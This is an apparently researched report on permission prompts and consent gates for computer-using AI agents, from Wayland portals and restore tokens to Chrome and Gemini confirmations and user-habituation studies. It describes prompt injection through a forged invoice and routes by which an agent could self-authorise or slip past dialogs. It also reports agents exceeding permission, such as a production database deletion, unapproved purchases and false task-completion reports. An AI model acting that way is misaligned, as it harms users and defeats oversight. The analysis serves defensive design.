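Before step 5, the agent is held back because this route has no channel for emulated input, so a confirmation gate has no events to intercept. A harness that ignores the dialog can't send a click this way, even if text in the plumber's PDF has convinced the model that the user already agreed. The portal also has older calls that send one event at a time, but a program may use them only after the session has started with access to the relevant device.

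This kind of hold works only once per session. In an August 2020 update to the Wayland developers' mailing list, Hutterer wrote that once the program has its connection, the portal "has no further say in the matter", although he expected that to change. The session also has no equivalent of "Choose Apps" on a Mac. The user can select a pointer without a keyboard, but can't use the portal's device options to confine the pointer to the mail program.

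The developers' *Tracking issue for portal support* lists the libei connection as "not planned" for wlroots, a library used by several compositors. *Exploring the Fragmentation of Wayland, an xdotool adventure*, by xdotool's maintainer, notes that some compositors offer their own extensions for virtual keyboards. On those desktops, programs may be able to send input without going through the portal's dialog.

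Programs written for X11 usually run under Wayland through a translator called Xwayland. Since version 23.2.0, Xwayland has been able to turn their XTEST requests into portal sessions, as Hutterer explains in *libei integrations in the XDG RemoteDesktop and InputCapture portals*. The program sends a click as before, and the user gets a dialog. The dialog may not identify the program clearly. On KDE, one of the two main Linux desktops, xdotool's maintainer got a dialog stating that "transient" had requested control of input devices. Identification is more reliable for programs installed through Flatpak, a system that runs applications in a sandbox, because they have an identifier that Hutterer called "somewhat unfakable" in an earlier message to the same mailing list.

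### Persistence and the restore token

In SelectDevices, the application can ask for one of three persistence settings:

| Setting | How long the permission lasts | What happens when the agent needs another session |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the default | This session only | The user gets a new dialog |
| 1 | While the application is running | No new dialog until the agent has quit and started again |
| 2 | Until someone revokes it | No new dialog, even months later |

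If the user agrees to let the permission persist, the portal returns a restore token in its response to Start. The application saves the token and passes it to SelectDevices next time to restore the earlier permission. Each token works only once, so every restored session comes with a new one. According to Flatpak's *Remote Desktop* reference for desktop developers, the desktop ignores the saved permission and prompts as usual if it can't restore the session, for example because a monitor or window is no longer there.

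With setting 2, the user's consent applies to the application rather than to a single session. As with the macOS switch, a user who had approved the agent for an earlier job would see no dialog when the agent opened a session to pay the plumber. The agent still opens and closes sessions, but closing one no longer ends the user's consent.

For a while, KDE didn't respect the user's choice in the dialog. Szczygieł (2026), in *Remote desktop restore token is given when restore is unchecked*, reported that an application could get a working token even after the user had unticked the box for restoring the session. The developers confirmed that the dialog's answer "was ignored" and fixed the bug in version 6.6.6. On affected systems, people who meant to allow one session had given the application lasting access.

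Revoking access also used to be difficult because KDE had no settings page for these permissions. Redondo (2025) wrote in *Configuring Portal Permissions in Plasma* that they "disappear into the void". Plasma 6.5, a release of KDE's desktop, added a page that lists the sessions each application can restore and what it can record and control. Users can revoke the sessions there.

### Too many dialogs, or nobody to answer

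A program that handles its sessions badly can trigger many prompts. In *Linux client repeatedly opens GNOME Remote Desktop permission dialogs and ignores restore_token*, a customer of the remote-support product ScreenConnect reported about eight dialogs each time the viewer started on GNOME, the other main desktop. The customer traced the calls and found that the client opened a session, sent a single key event, such as one for Shift, closed the session and started over. The client asked for setting 2 and received a valid token every time, but never used the token.

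After Xwayland began translating XTEST requests, KDE users who clicked an old-style tray icon could see a dialog about remote control. A developer explained in KDE's bug report *"Remote control requested" dialog shows up after clicking on the tray icon* that KDE itself used XTEST to pass clicks to these icons. Game controllers also triggered the dialog. In the forum thread *Remote control requested*, one player complained of being thrown out of a game every 15 minutes to answer it. Such warnings are nearly always false alarms, and a real request from an agent would look much the same.

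Bolton (2025) is a developer of Synergy, a program that shares one keyboard and mouse between computers. In *Plans for Wayland permission dialogs*, Bolton reports sometimes seeing the dialogs hundreds of times a day and admits to often accepting them without checking which application had requested permission. Bolton also wrote a tool that accepts them automatically, but urged people not to use it. Few users see nearly that many dialogs, so this is weak evidence about people in general.

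Permission prompts can block remote input when nobody is at the machine to answer them. Plata (2024), in *Remote input permissions not remembered across reboot*, reported that KDE asked for permission again after every restart, which made remote input impossible on a computer with no mouse or keyboard. *Be able to whitelist a binary* describes a GNOME user who wanted to use a phone as a touchpad but needed a physical mouse to allow it at every start. An agent that starts work overnight would also be stuck until someone answered the prompt.

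In *Chrome Remote Desktop Support for GNOME/Wayland*, a discussion started by Salman, the GNOME developer Jonas Ådahl argued that portals are the wrong tool for remote login because they are designed for a person at the computer who can make an explicit choice. Remote login has no such person and may have to start a new desktop session, so in his view it needs a system component that is more trusted than an application.

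### What the remedies give up

Restore tokens are the simplest remedy, but they turn a session permission into an application permission. Sariputra (2024), in *Persistence in the remote desktop portal does not work across reboots*, found that KDE's tokens stopped working after a restart. KDE fixed this in version 6.1.1.

Since Plasma 6.3, KDE has also had a pre-authorisation table. A user can add an application to it with one terminal command, and the portal then skips the dialog. Sitter's example, in *implement a secondary permission system*, is someone who connects to a home computer over SSH, a text-only remote connection, and needs to turn on remote desktop. According to the *kcm* change description, KDE has since moved its own remote desktop server to this method.

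Because the command needs no dialog, an agent with a shell under the user's account could presumably run it and authorise itself, which a trusted path should prevent. The table also identifies programs by name. For programs outside a sandbox, KDE takes the identifier from the systemd unit, the record Linux uses to start and track a program, and users can create such units by hand. If a program has no identifier, the user can authorise an empty one, but that entry doesn't distinguish between programs that lack one.

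Plasma 6.4 has a broader setting that lets old X11 programs control the pointer and keyboard without asking. Users in the forum thread found that it removed the dialogs. It also restores the X11 rule for sending input, so any agent that can run an X11 automation tool could click without consent.

Reusing sessions is less drastic. Xwayland creates a new portal session for each X11 program, but with a change by Redondo, KDE's compositor keeps old sessions and reuses them when the command line matches, so running xdotool several times doesn't always produce several prompts. However, the command for a left click, "xdotool click 1", is the same whatever is under the pointer. If the user approved it once to close a pop-up, the same approval could cover a later click on "Pay".

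For unattended machines, KDE is replacing the consent dialog with a login. Edmundson's *What’s Happening In KDE Remote Desktop* describes a mode planned for Plasma 6.8 that shows a login screen when someone connects and removes the session from the machine's own monitors so that colleagues in the office can't watch. This suits a person working from home, but it would be a weaker check on an agent, because software can store a password and nobody near the machine would see what it was doing.

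### Could an approved session answer the next dialog?

An agent that already has a session might later need another permission, or a second program might request one. The desktop would then show a dialog while the agent could still send clicks.

According to the *EI Protocol documentation*, the compositor can control when a program may send emulated events, so it could stop those clicks. In the proposal Gilg quoted, Hutterer gave the example of suspending emulated input during a password prompt, but called it "made-up".

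The RemoteDesktop documentation doesn't require a compositor to block emulated input while a portal dialog is open. Bolton's tool has answered portal dialogs on at least one developer's computer, though Bolton doesn't describe it as using an approved libei session. Windows moves its elevation prompt to a separate desktop by default, whereas on Linux the protection depends on the compositor.

### Permission for one task

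A browser can tie consent to a task instead of a connection. Google's personal agent, Gemini Spark, gained this ability in late July 2026, first in the United States. Sood (2026), in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*, reported that the agent can use the accounts the user is signed in to and, with permission, saved login details.

According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Chrome asks for permission to connect to Spark the first time the agent needs to browse on a device, and Spark then asks for confirmation before every task that involves browsing. The connection permission lasts until the user turns the feature off for that device, while each confirmation should cover only the current task. Permission to sign in to a website with a saved password is separate and stays in Chrome's settings until the user removes it.

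A request to perform a task is easier for the user to judge than a request to control the keyboard and pointer, because the user knows what the agent is supposed to achieve. But when the prompt to pay the plumber's invoice appears, Spark may not have opened the PDF yet, so the prompt can't reliably show the account number. The user would be agreeing to a goal, and an attacker could still supply the details. Chrome also requires confirmation for some individual steps, and those prompts can appear after the agent has found the details.

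Google engineers have also proposed limits that the browser would enforce. Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026) reported the plan on November 24, and *谷歌拟给浏览器AI加道“权限锁”* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the details. The prototype extends WebDriver BiDi, a protocol for automating browsers, with permissions for particular websites and for actions such as clicking and typing. A user could let an agent look for products in a shop but keep it away from an outside payment site. The user could also interrupt the task or revoke its permissions.

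For the invoice, such limits could restrict the agent to the user's email and the bank. They couldn't treat "Pay" differently from the other buttons on the bank's page, because the prototype doesn't distinguish buttons by what they do. An agent with permission to click on a site could still press "Delete" there.

### Who decides when it is over

The portal's documentation sets no time limit for a session and does not define a task. The application can close the session, and the session should also close if the compositor disconnects the emulated input. Unless one of these happens, a harness that opened a session for the invoice could keep it for the rest of the day and use it for anything else. ScreenConnect's client closed its sessions too soon and flooded the user with dialogs. A harness that never closes its session would need only one dialog, so developers have a reason to make sessions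 long. For payments, it would be better for the harness to close the session when the bank confirms the transfer and not to ask for a restore token.

Clicking "Stop" in Chrome's side panel doesn't necessarily stop a Spark task. The agent then chooses its next step, which may be to give up, switch to another tool, or move to a remote browser that doesn't run on the user's computer. To cancel everything, the user has to click "Stop" in Spark's own text box. Google also warns that Spark may move to the remote browser if the user closes the computer before the task is finished. A bank would probably ask for a new sign-in there, and the agent would have to wait for the user to take over.

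If nobody stops the agent, it decides when the task is finished. Google says it may wrongly report a task as done. It could also keep going after the task is done. For example, after paying J. Marsh, it might find a second invoice in the same email and treat that as part of the task.

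## Consent per action: agents and browsers that ask before a step

When a user approves the task "Pay the plumber's invoice", the agent hasn't opened the PDF yet. With per-action consent, the agent asks later, when it has the account number and is about to send the money, so the prompt can show the actual payment. Choosing when to ask is difficult because the agent may take dozens of small steps before it reaches the bank's "Pay" button, and some part of the system has to recognise which step needs the user's confirmation.

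### What counts as an action

In Google's developer documentation for Gemini, a click is a function call with two coordinates, 450 and 120, and a statement of intent, "Click the search box to type the destination." The intent makes the call readable, but the model writes it, so it is no more reliable than any other prompt text from the agent. An older action in the same documentation types text at a given position. To do this, Google's sample code clicks the position, selects all the existing text, deletes it, types the new text and, if the model requests it, presses Enter. All of these steps count as one action, even though pressing Enter could submit a form.

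"Send this message" is an action in a different sense, because it groups several clicks and some typing by their effect on someone else. Products that operate ordinary applications usually ask for confirmation at this level. *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Gemini can handle tasks on a Mac that involve dozens of actions. A prompt for each would interrupt the user dozens of times, mostly about clicks that open a menu or move to the next field. Most people can decide whether they want to send $480 to J. Marsh, but few could judge those individual clicks.

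The gate then has to detect which click completes a payment. This is easier with coding agents, because a programmer can read the same shell command that the agent sends.

### Chrome's confirmations

Chrome's built-in agent, auto browse, has three kinds of step confirmation, which Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, described for the browser's security team:

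- Before the agent goes to certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or personal medical information, Chrome checks the site against a fixed list and asks the user.
- Before the agent signs in with a saved password, Chrome asks for permission. The model has no direct access to the passwords.
- Before a purchase, a payment, a message or another consequential step, the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or ask the user to complete the step.

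The first two prompts are fairly dependable, because ordinary code checks the list and the agent can't use a saved password without going through Chrome. But neither is about the payment itself. In the invoice example, the first prompt appears when the agent opens the bank's website, and agreeing to it lets the agent in whatever account number the PDF contains. The second never appears because the user is already signed in. That leaves the third, which appears only if the system recognises a payment from what is happening on the page. Parker compares this to Google's other safety classifiers and writes that the company is still improving its accuracy in edge cases.

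A list of sensitive sites also can't include a site that a criminal set up last week, and a forged invoice might link to one with the words "Pay online". In Chrome, a model decides whether a new site is relevant to the task before the agent may go there. However, if the task is to pay a plumber's invoice, a fake payment page would look relevant, so again only the third confirmation could stop the payment.

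Google's later description sounds firmer. In *Future Mode Part 2*, a post for business customers, Berschadski (2026) wrote that auto browse stops before finalising a contract, submitting a financial transaction or sending a mass email, with Chrome as "the enforcement mechanism". Chrome rejects an agent's actions while its task is waiting, so it can enforce a pause, but only once something has triggered it. Google gives no figure in either post for how often the agent fails to recognise a payment.

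Sometimes the agent hands over the step instead of asking about it. In Parker's example of buying a T-shirt, the agent stops and offers a "Take over task" button. The user then presses the button on the shop's own page, so nobody has to write an accurate confirmation prompt. This may not expose a forged invoice, though, because the agent has already filled in the form and the user may only glance at it.

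### How other agents decide when to ask

Fixed rules can apply to commands as well as sites. Wang and colleagues report in their survey that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a blocklist that matches commands such as curl and wget, which transfer data over a network. Injected text can't change such a rule, but the rule misses other commands that have the same effect, such as running a Python script that uploads the file itself. OpenAI's Codex mostly relies on a sandbox instead, and prompts the user only when a command needs to go outside it. This works well for editing code but does little for paying bills, because a bank transfer has to leave the sandbox, and so does every harmless click on the bank's website.

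Users can also write their own rules. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, lets them allow or deny particular tools, and Claude Code lets them specify which actions it may take, must ask about or may not take. A user's rules can reflect facts that no company has, such as which supplier the user always pays by hand, but they don't cover what the user didn't foresee. Wang and colleagues found that end users mostly write rules in ordinary language, which the agent's own model then has to interpret. The rules that separate software enforces are mostly configuration files or code, and developers or administrators usually write them. A rule such as "Always ask me before sending money" in a file of instructions may therefore work only if the model follows it.

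In Chrome, a second model called the User Alignment Critic checks each action the agent proposes. Google gives the critic only a description of the action and no unfiltered page content, so that web pages can't influence it directly. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic vetoes it and returns a reason, and the agent makes a new plan. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user.

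Wang and colleagues found no product with this type of check as of April 2026. But Google had announced Chrome's critic the previous December, and Berschadski still listed it in August. Chrome doesn't appear in the survey's tables, so the count of zero applies only to the systems sampled. The critic would probably not help with a forged invoice, because the user asked for the invoice to be paid and the critic can't access the document that contains the wrong account number.

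A model could also estimate the risk of each action and prompt the user only above a threshold. The survey's best example is a research system called RTBAS, which stopped all targeted attacks in its own experiments and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2 percent. Wang and colleagues write that no product has adopted this approach, but they also describe the coding tool Cursor as prompting for high-risk actions, and Google's developer interface can mark an action as needing confirmation. A risk score can be too low or too high. A $480 payment to a tradesman looks routine even if the invoice is forged, while a large transfer between the user's own accounts might look alarming.

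The last option is to let the acting model decide when to ask. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, formalizes this by having the agent turn to a person when its confidence is low. This helps when the agent is unsure, for example between two plumbers with similar names, but it is poorly suited to prompt injection because a model misled by injected text may be quite confident.

### Copilot Studio's review requests

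Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building business agents, also relies on the model's judgement. When its computer-using agent needs confirmation or more information, it can email a human reviewer through Outlook and show a card in the agent's activity panel. The reviewer answers an emailed confirmation request by typing "Yes" or "No" in a text box. The workflow stays paused until the reviewer responds, and stops if nobody does so before the deadline.

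This handles silence cautiously, but only if the model sends a request. Microsoft warns that the requests depend on "probabilistic AI model behavior", so they may fail to appear when a person would want a pause, or appear when no pause is necessary. It tells customers not to rely on them as a fail-safe or as a guarantee that the agent will ask before it proceeds. Chrome's list of sensitive sites doesn't have this weakness, because the same address gives the same result every time. Chrome's confirmation for payments is more like Microsoft's feature, and the phrase "will try to pause" is a milder version of Microsoft's warning.

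The request may also reach the wrong person. Microsoft normally sends it to the maker of the computer-use tool, who may not be the employee whose task the agent is doing. If the agent were paying the plumber's invoice for an office manager, a developer in another department might have to decide whether the account number is right. The email's main fields identify the agent, the tool and the deadline, and it links to the agent's activity. The rest of the email's content depends on the question the model generates.

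The model may request information that it shouldn't have. Microsoft tells reviewers not to enter passwords, PINs or card numbers, partly because their replies may remain in an organisation's logs. The feature is still a preview, and Microsoft doesn't recommend it for production use.

### A survey of approval mechanisms

Wang and colleagues studied 59 academic papers and 26 security plugins as well as the 21 production systems. They found a mechanism for approving actions at runtime in five of the papers and four of the plugins, alongside the 15 systems, and compared these mechanisms along six dimensions:

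| Dimension | Common in products | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | A single command or call | A batch of actions, or a whole plan |
| How much one approval covers | One command | An amount that depends on the risk |
| What triggers the prompt | Every action, a sandbox boundary, a listed pattern or a user's rule | The agent's own low confidence |
| Which answers are possible | Allow or deny, often with an option to remember | Changing the action before approving it |
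| How the product reduces the number of prompts | "Always allow" | Risk screening |
| What the prompt shows | The raw command, or almost nothing | An explanation of the risk, or a preview of the changes |

The last row is the most discouraging because the fullest information comes with the least common types of approval. For example, the coding agent Devin presents its plan at the start and its finished code changes at the end. The everyday prompt covers one command and shows it on a single line, which a programmer may understand but most other people won't.

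Automatic approval inside a sandbox reduced prompts more than any other method for which the survey gives a figure. Anthropic reported that this approach removed 84 percent of Claude Code's prompts. Its safety depends on the sandbox being set up correctly.

The counts are approximate. The researchers worked from public documentation. Two of them agreed on the categories using a fifth of the material, then one classified the rest while the other spot-checked the results. They list only 13 systems, not 15, in their detailed comparison of runtime approval. Many of the 21 are coding tools, so the survey is better evidence about prompts for shell commands than about prompts for clicks.

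### What the main agents confirm

Google added computer use to Gemini's Mac application on November 19, 2026, for subscribers in the United States. Deutscher quotes the company's promise that users choose the applications, watch each step and "approve key actions before they happen", but "key actions" is vague. *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026), a news site's summary of Google's documentation, describes confirmation prompts before sensitive operations, which isn't much more specific.

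Cross also reports a warning that Gemini can read multi-factor authentication codes, the one-time codes that banks and other services send to confirm a sign-in or payment. The bank may send such a code before it pays the invoice to a new account. If the text message also appears on the user's Mac, the agent might be able to read the code and type it in, and the bank's check would then no longer show that a person had approved the payment.

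Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* is a help page for a beta feature on certain Pixel and Samsung phones. According to the page, Gemini aims to ask before it sends a message to a driver or changes a delivery address. For passwords, payment details, new accounts and the final step of a transaction, it may instead pause and have the user take control.

Leaving the last step to the user is a good rule for payments if the agent follows it. Google lists "Completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission" among the mistakes Gemini might make, along with handing over a step it could have done itself. Google also tells users that they are responsible for unexpected purchases and that monitoring the task is the most important protection. But someone who has to watch every step benefits much less from having an agent.

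A related feature for desktop and web tasks lets the user check parts of the work before the agent carries them out. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* tells users to review each task and then confirm or decline it.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools differ more from each other than Google's do. As of April 2026, Claude Code by default asked before every shell command and showed file edits as a comparison of old and new text. ChatGPT asked before its Actions, which are calls to outside services, but the prompt gave no context.

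| Agent | When it asks or hands over | Remembered permission | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome auto browse, August 2026 | Sensitive sites, saved passwords, payments, messages, contracts | Use of saved passwords, for each site | Parker; Berschadski; Google's help page on auto browse |
| Gemini on Android, June 2026 | Messages, changed details, sign-in, payment details, final transactions | Use of screen automation as a whole | Google |
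| Gemini on a Mac, November 2026 | "Key actions" | "Always allow", which carries over to later tasks | Deutscher; Cross |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | Shell commands and file edits | "Always allow" | Wang and colleagues |
| Codex, April 2026 | Commands that go beyond the sandbox | Automatic approval inside the sandbox | Wang and colleagues |
| ChatGPT Actions, April 2026 | Calls to outside services | None: allow or deny only | Wang and colleagues |

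Codex's approvals for operating applications on a Mac are separate from these.

### How one answer becomes a standing grant

"Allow once" lets the held action through without saving a permission. "Allow for this session" also saves a grant, which the gate checks before showing another prompt. If a later action matches the grant, the gate delivers the action without a prompt. "Always allow" works the same way, except that the grant does not expire.

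The actions a grant covers matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose that in March, the user pays an electricity bill through the agent and selects "Always allow". If the software records the payee and the account, a $480 payment to a plumber in May triggers a new prompt. If it records "payments on this bank's website", it applies the March approval to the plumber's invoice and sends the $480 without a prompt, even if the invoice is forged.

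Wang and colleagues call the gradual widening of permissions "scope creep". In most of the products they examined, permissions could grow during a session but not shrink. The exceptions they name are OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Cursor's administrator settings. They add that users rarely withdraw permissions even where they can. As an example of the damage, they cite Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database in July 2025. However, they trace that incident to a sandbox setting that gave the agent write access to live data, so it isn't clear that remembered approvals contributed.

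A system could instead predict a user's next answer from past ones. One research system in the survey predicted users' decisions with 85.1 percent accuracy, which would avoid many prompts about reading files. That accuracy would be far too low for payments, because roughly one prediction in seven would be wrong.

In *SkillGuard*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a way to remember an approval without broadening what it allows. Their framework is for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to teach an agent a new kind of task. Each skill comes with a manifest that lists the permissions it needs. Each entry names an ability, such as writing files, and specifies whether the agent may use it freely, must ask first or may not use it. An entry can also set constraints, such as requiring the files to be inside the current project folder.

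If an entry requires confirmation, the user can select "Allow once", "Allow this session" or "Deny". After "Allow this session", SkillGuard adds a grant for that session and copies the constraints from the original entry into it. The agent can then write more files in the project folder without asking, but the approval doesn't cover files anywhere else. A grant for a payment tool could follow the same pattern:

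```
ILLUSTRATION: A REMEMBERED APPROVAL WITH LIMITS

Ability:      send a payment
Constraints:  payee J. Marsh, account ending 4471, at most $480
Granted by:   the user
Expires:      when this session ends
```

A changed account number would not match this record. A second payment to the same account might still go through unnoticed, so the grant would also need a limit on the number or total amount of payments.

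Copying the constraints helps only if the original entry has some, and SkillGuard's format makes them optional. A dishonest author could also publish a skill with a manifest that requests everything. This problem did not arise in the framework's test because the researchers wrote the manifests themselves, using the safe versions of 50 skills in SkillInject, a public benchmark that pairs safe skills with versions containing attacks. They then ran the versions with attacks on three coding agents. SkillGuard reduced the success rate from 35.3 to 20.7 percent for attacks that blended into the instructions, and from 36.7 to 18.0 percent for obvious attacks. Two agents completed as many legitimate tasks as before, but Codex completed 32 of 41, down from 40.

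The test involved no users and approved every request that a manifest declared, so it provides no evidence about whether "Allow this session" reduces prompts or whether people understand its limits. Pan and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the protection, because a real user might refuse a suspicious request. But the test blocked actions that the manifest didn't declare, whereas the design calls for asking the user about them, and a user who approved one could let through an attack that the test stopped.

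SkillGuard would also need finer categories for the bank's website. It treats interaction with web pages as a single ability, which a constraint could perhaps restrict to one site, but not to one payee. If the user selected "Allow this session" when the agent first clicked on the bank's page, the same grant would cover the click on "Pay".

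## Whether people read the prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93 percent. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many people click without reading. That may be right, but the rate alone can't show it, because most of what a coding agent asks for is harmless and a careful reader would approve it too.

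An approval rate mixes three quantities. If *h* is the share of requests that deserve refusal, *g* the share of good requests that the user approves and *b* the share of bad ones that the user approves, then:

```
approval rate = (1 − h) × g  +  h × b
```

Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are bad. A user who reads everything and refuses exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97 percent, but so does a user who refuses 30 requests at random and catches about one of the bad ones. A researcher has to measure *b* to tell these users apart, which requires knowing which requests were bad, for example by planting some.

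The rate also depends on which requests produce a prompt. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, give the example of someone who sees a security warning on two websites, leaves the first and visits the second nine times anyway. This person has clicked through one warning out of two if the browser remembers the decision, but nine out of ten if it asks on every visit. "Always allow" in an agent likewise removes routine requests from the count, so the rise from 93 to 97 percent doesn't show that people became less careful.

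### Browser warnings

Browser warnings offer some of the best evidence on *b*, because researchers can observe them at a huge scale. Akhawe and Felt counted how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013. The data came from people who had agreed to share usage statistics and were browsing as usual. This is how often they clicked through:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
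|---|---|---|
| The site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The site's security certificate has a problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The list behind the malware and phishing warnings had very few false entries, so nearly everyone who clicked through was making a mistake. People made the right choice more than three quarters of the time. The certificate warnings are harder to interpret because a badly configured server can trigger them without any attack. Akhawe and Felt point out that a person who clicks through may have ignored the warning or correctly judged it a false alarm.

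Wang and colleagues compare approval fatigue in agents to these certificate warnings and write that users click through more than 90 percent of them without reading. The click-through rates measured in the field are well below that. A 2009 laboratory study of older warnings did find rates of 90 percent or more, but when other researchers repeated it, over 40 percent of their participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through.

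Chrome users clicked through 81.8 percent of warnings about an unknown certificate issuer but only 57.4 percent of those about an expired certificate, a difference that is hard to explain unless some of them read the text. But 47 percent of those who clicked through decided within 1.5 seconds, and people decided fastest when the error was the most common one.

Technical skill didn't seem to make people more likely to heed warnings. Firefox users clicked through 34.8 percent of phishing warnings on Linux and 8.9 percent on Windows, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may feel safer or more curious. Many users of coding agents are programmers, so it would be unwise to assume that they read prompts more carefully than other people.

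The browser figures show how well a prompt can work in favourable conditions, since a malware warning fills the page, appears rarely and is nearly always right. An agent's prompt may be the user's fortieth that day, and it usually concerns something they asked for.

### Phone permissions

Early versions of Android listed an application's permissions just before installation, which is closer to how an agent asks for permission. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed 25 more at a coffee shop. In the survey, 17.5 percent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an application.

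People may exaggerate their caution in a survey, so the researchers also watched the interview participants install a coupon application. After each person passed the permissions page, an interviewer asked what was on it. Of the 24 people in this analysis, four had looked at the permissions, ten hadn't looked but knew about them, and ten didn't know the page listed any. Three of those who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. About 90 percent of applications showed a list of permissions.

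Reading the prompts wouldn't always have helped. Only eight of 302 survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what permissions meant. The scoring was strict, and about half of all answers contained at least one correct choice, but some mistakes were serious. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let the application charge their credit card as knew what it actually allowed.

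The same participants were much more interested in other users' opinions. In the interviews, 88 percent read reviews while choosing the application, and several had learned about permissions from them. Felt and colleagues therefore hoped that a careful minority could warn everyone else. That could work for a popular application, but not for a single action such as a $480 transfer to J. Marsh, which no other user will have reviewed.

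People also accept things they would rather refuse. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified phones to use for a week. The phones recorded each time an app used a protected feature and sometimes took a screenshot. Under Android's rules at the time, participants had already authorised all of these uses by installing the apps. When they saw the screenshots afterwards, at least 80 percent of participants wanted to block at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of the requests.

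Participants' answers depended mainly on how private they considered the data and whether they understood why the application needed it. A real refusal might have broken an application they were using, but saying no in the survey had no such effect. The study is therefore stronger evidence that blanket approval hides disagreement than that people would refuse a third of requests in practice.

### What repetition does

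Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated, and it is partly involuntary. Brain scans show that the brain's visual areas respond less when a person sees the same image again. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) describes two experiments, one using brain scans and the other tracking the mouse pointer. In both, people habituated much less to a warning that kept changing its appearance than to a conventional one. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the changing design kept its advantage throughout a five-day experiment.

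Vance, Jenkins and colleagues added an experiment on people's own phones to *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), because a brain scan doesn't show whether anyone would click "Allow". They built an app store and asked students to install and rank three applications from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the application requested. Four permissions were forbidden, such as deleting the user's photos or charging a credit card. The students had to pass a quiz on these before they started, and were warned that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous applications.

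This experiment measures *b* directly, because everyone knew which requests to refuse. The analysis covered 102 students, who saw fewer than five prompts a day on average. At the start, they refused 87 percent of the forbidden requests. By the end, those who always saw the same prompt design refused 55 percent. The drop is good evidence that attention fades even when prompts are infrequent and the person has a reason to care.

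Refusals partly recovered after a day without prompts. In the paper's separate brain-scan experiment, where people saw 260 warnings a day, attention also partly recovered overnight but still declined overall.

Habituation can also make people miss a change in the text. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which online workers saw the same dialog repeatedly in quick succession before its message changed. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately. An agent's prompts are similar, with the same layout each time and only a few words that differ. A user who has approved 30 transfers to known suppliers may miss a new account number on the 31st.

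Seeing one kind of prompt often might even make people pay less attention to another kind. In *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues examine whether habituation to everyday notifications carries over to rare security warnings that resemble them. If it does, users could pay less attention to even their first payment prompt because it looks like the agent's file prompts.

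### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic has applied the planted-action method to an agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they believed was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

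Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3 percent of prompts overall, so the testers probably weren't answering entirely at random, although the two groups differ. Results from other studies in which researchers knew the right answer were much better:

| Who decided | What they were doing | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Students with a fixed prompt | Installing applications, after learning which permissions to refuse | 87% at first, 55% after three weeks |
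| Volunteers who saw a short description | Judging 12 agent requests, half of them harmful | 45% |
| Volunteers who saw the combined effect | Judging 12 agent requests, half of them harmful | 76% |
| Paid testers | Coding, with one dangerous command among routine prompts | 13.6% |

The volunteers in the middle rows took part in the study by Hossain and colleagues, where their only task was to judge requests. It measured how well people can recognise a bad request when they are looking for one. Anthropic's test comes closer to measuring whether they look at all. The tasks and the harmful requests also differed, so the gap between the results isn't a precise estimate of the effect of inattention. But it is a reason to distrust a prompt design that has succeeded only with people who were concentrating on it.

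Testers also blocked the dangerous command less often when it came later in a session, about 17 percent of the time early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people, and someone who has clicked through 50 prompts may be a faster and less careful worker to begin with. More importantly, about 83 percent missed the command even early in a session, so fatigue from that session can't explain most of the misses.

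Some testers may have read the command but not recognised the danger. Asking them right afterwards what the prompt had proposed, as Felt and colleagues did with their coupon shoppers, would help distinguish those who did not pay attention from those who did not understand. A complete test would also report how often the same people refused harmless requests, because someone who refuses every request will also refuse every attack.

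The result may be too pessimistic. The testers worked in a prepared environment with no code of their own to lose, and laboratory settings have made people careless with browser warnings before. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check that it sells. But even if people working on their own projects caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would still miss more than half of them.

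Many users no longer review every command. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were very broad, such as one allowing any Python command, which in effect allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

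People do object when the agent asks about something larger. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may be rejecting poor solutions rather than dangerous ones, so the figure is weak evidence about security. But it does show that the same people will read and refuse a proposal about work they care about.

### Changing how the prompt looks

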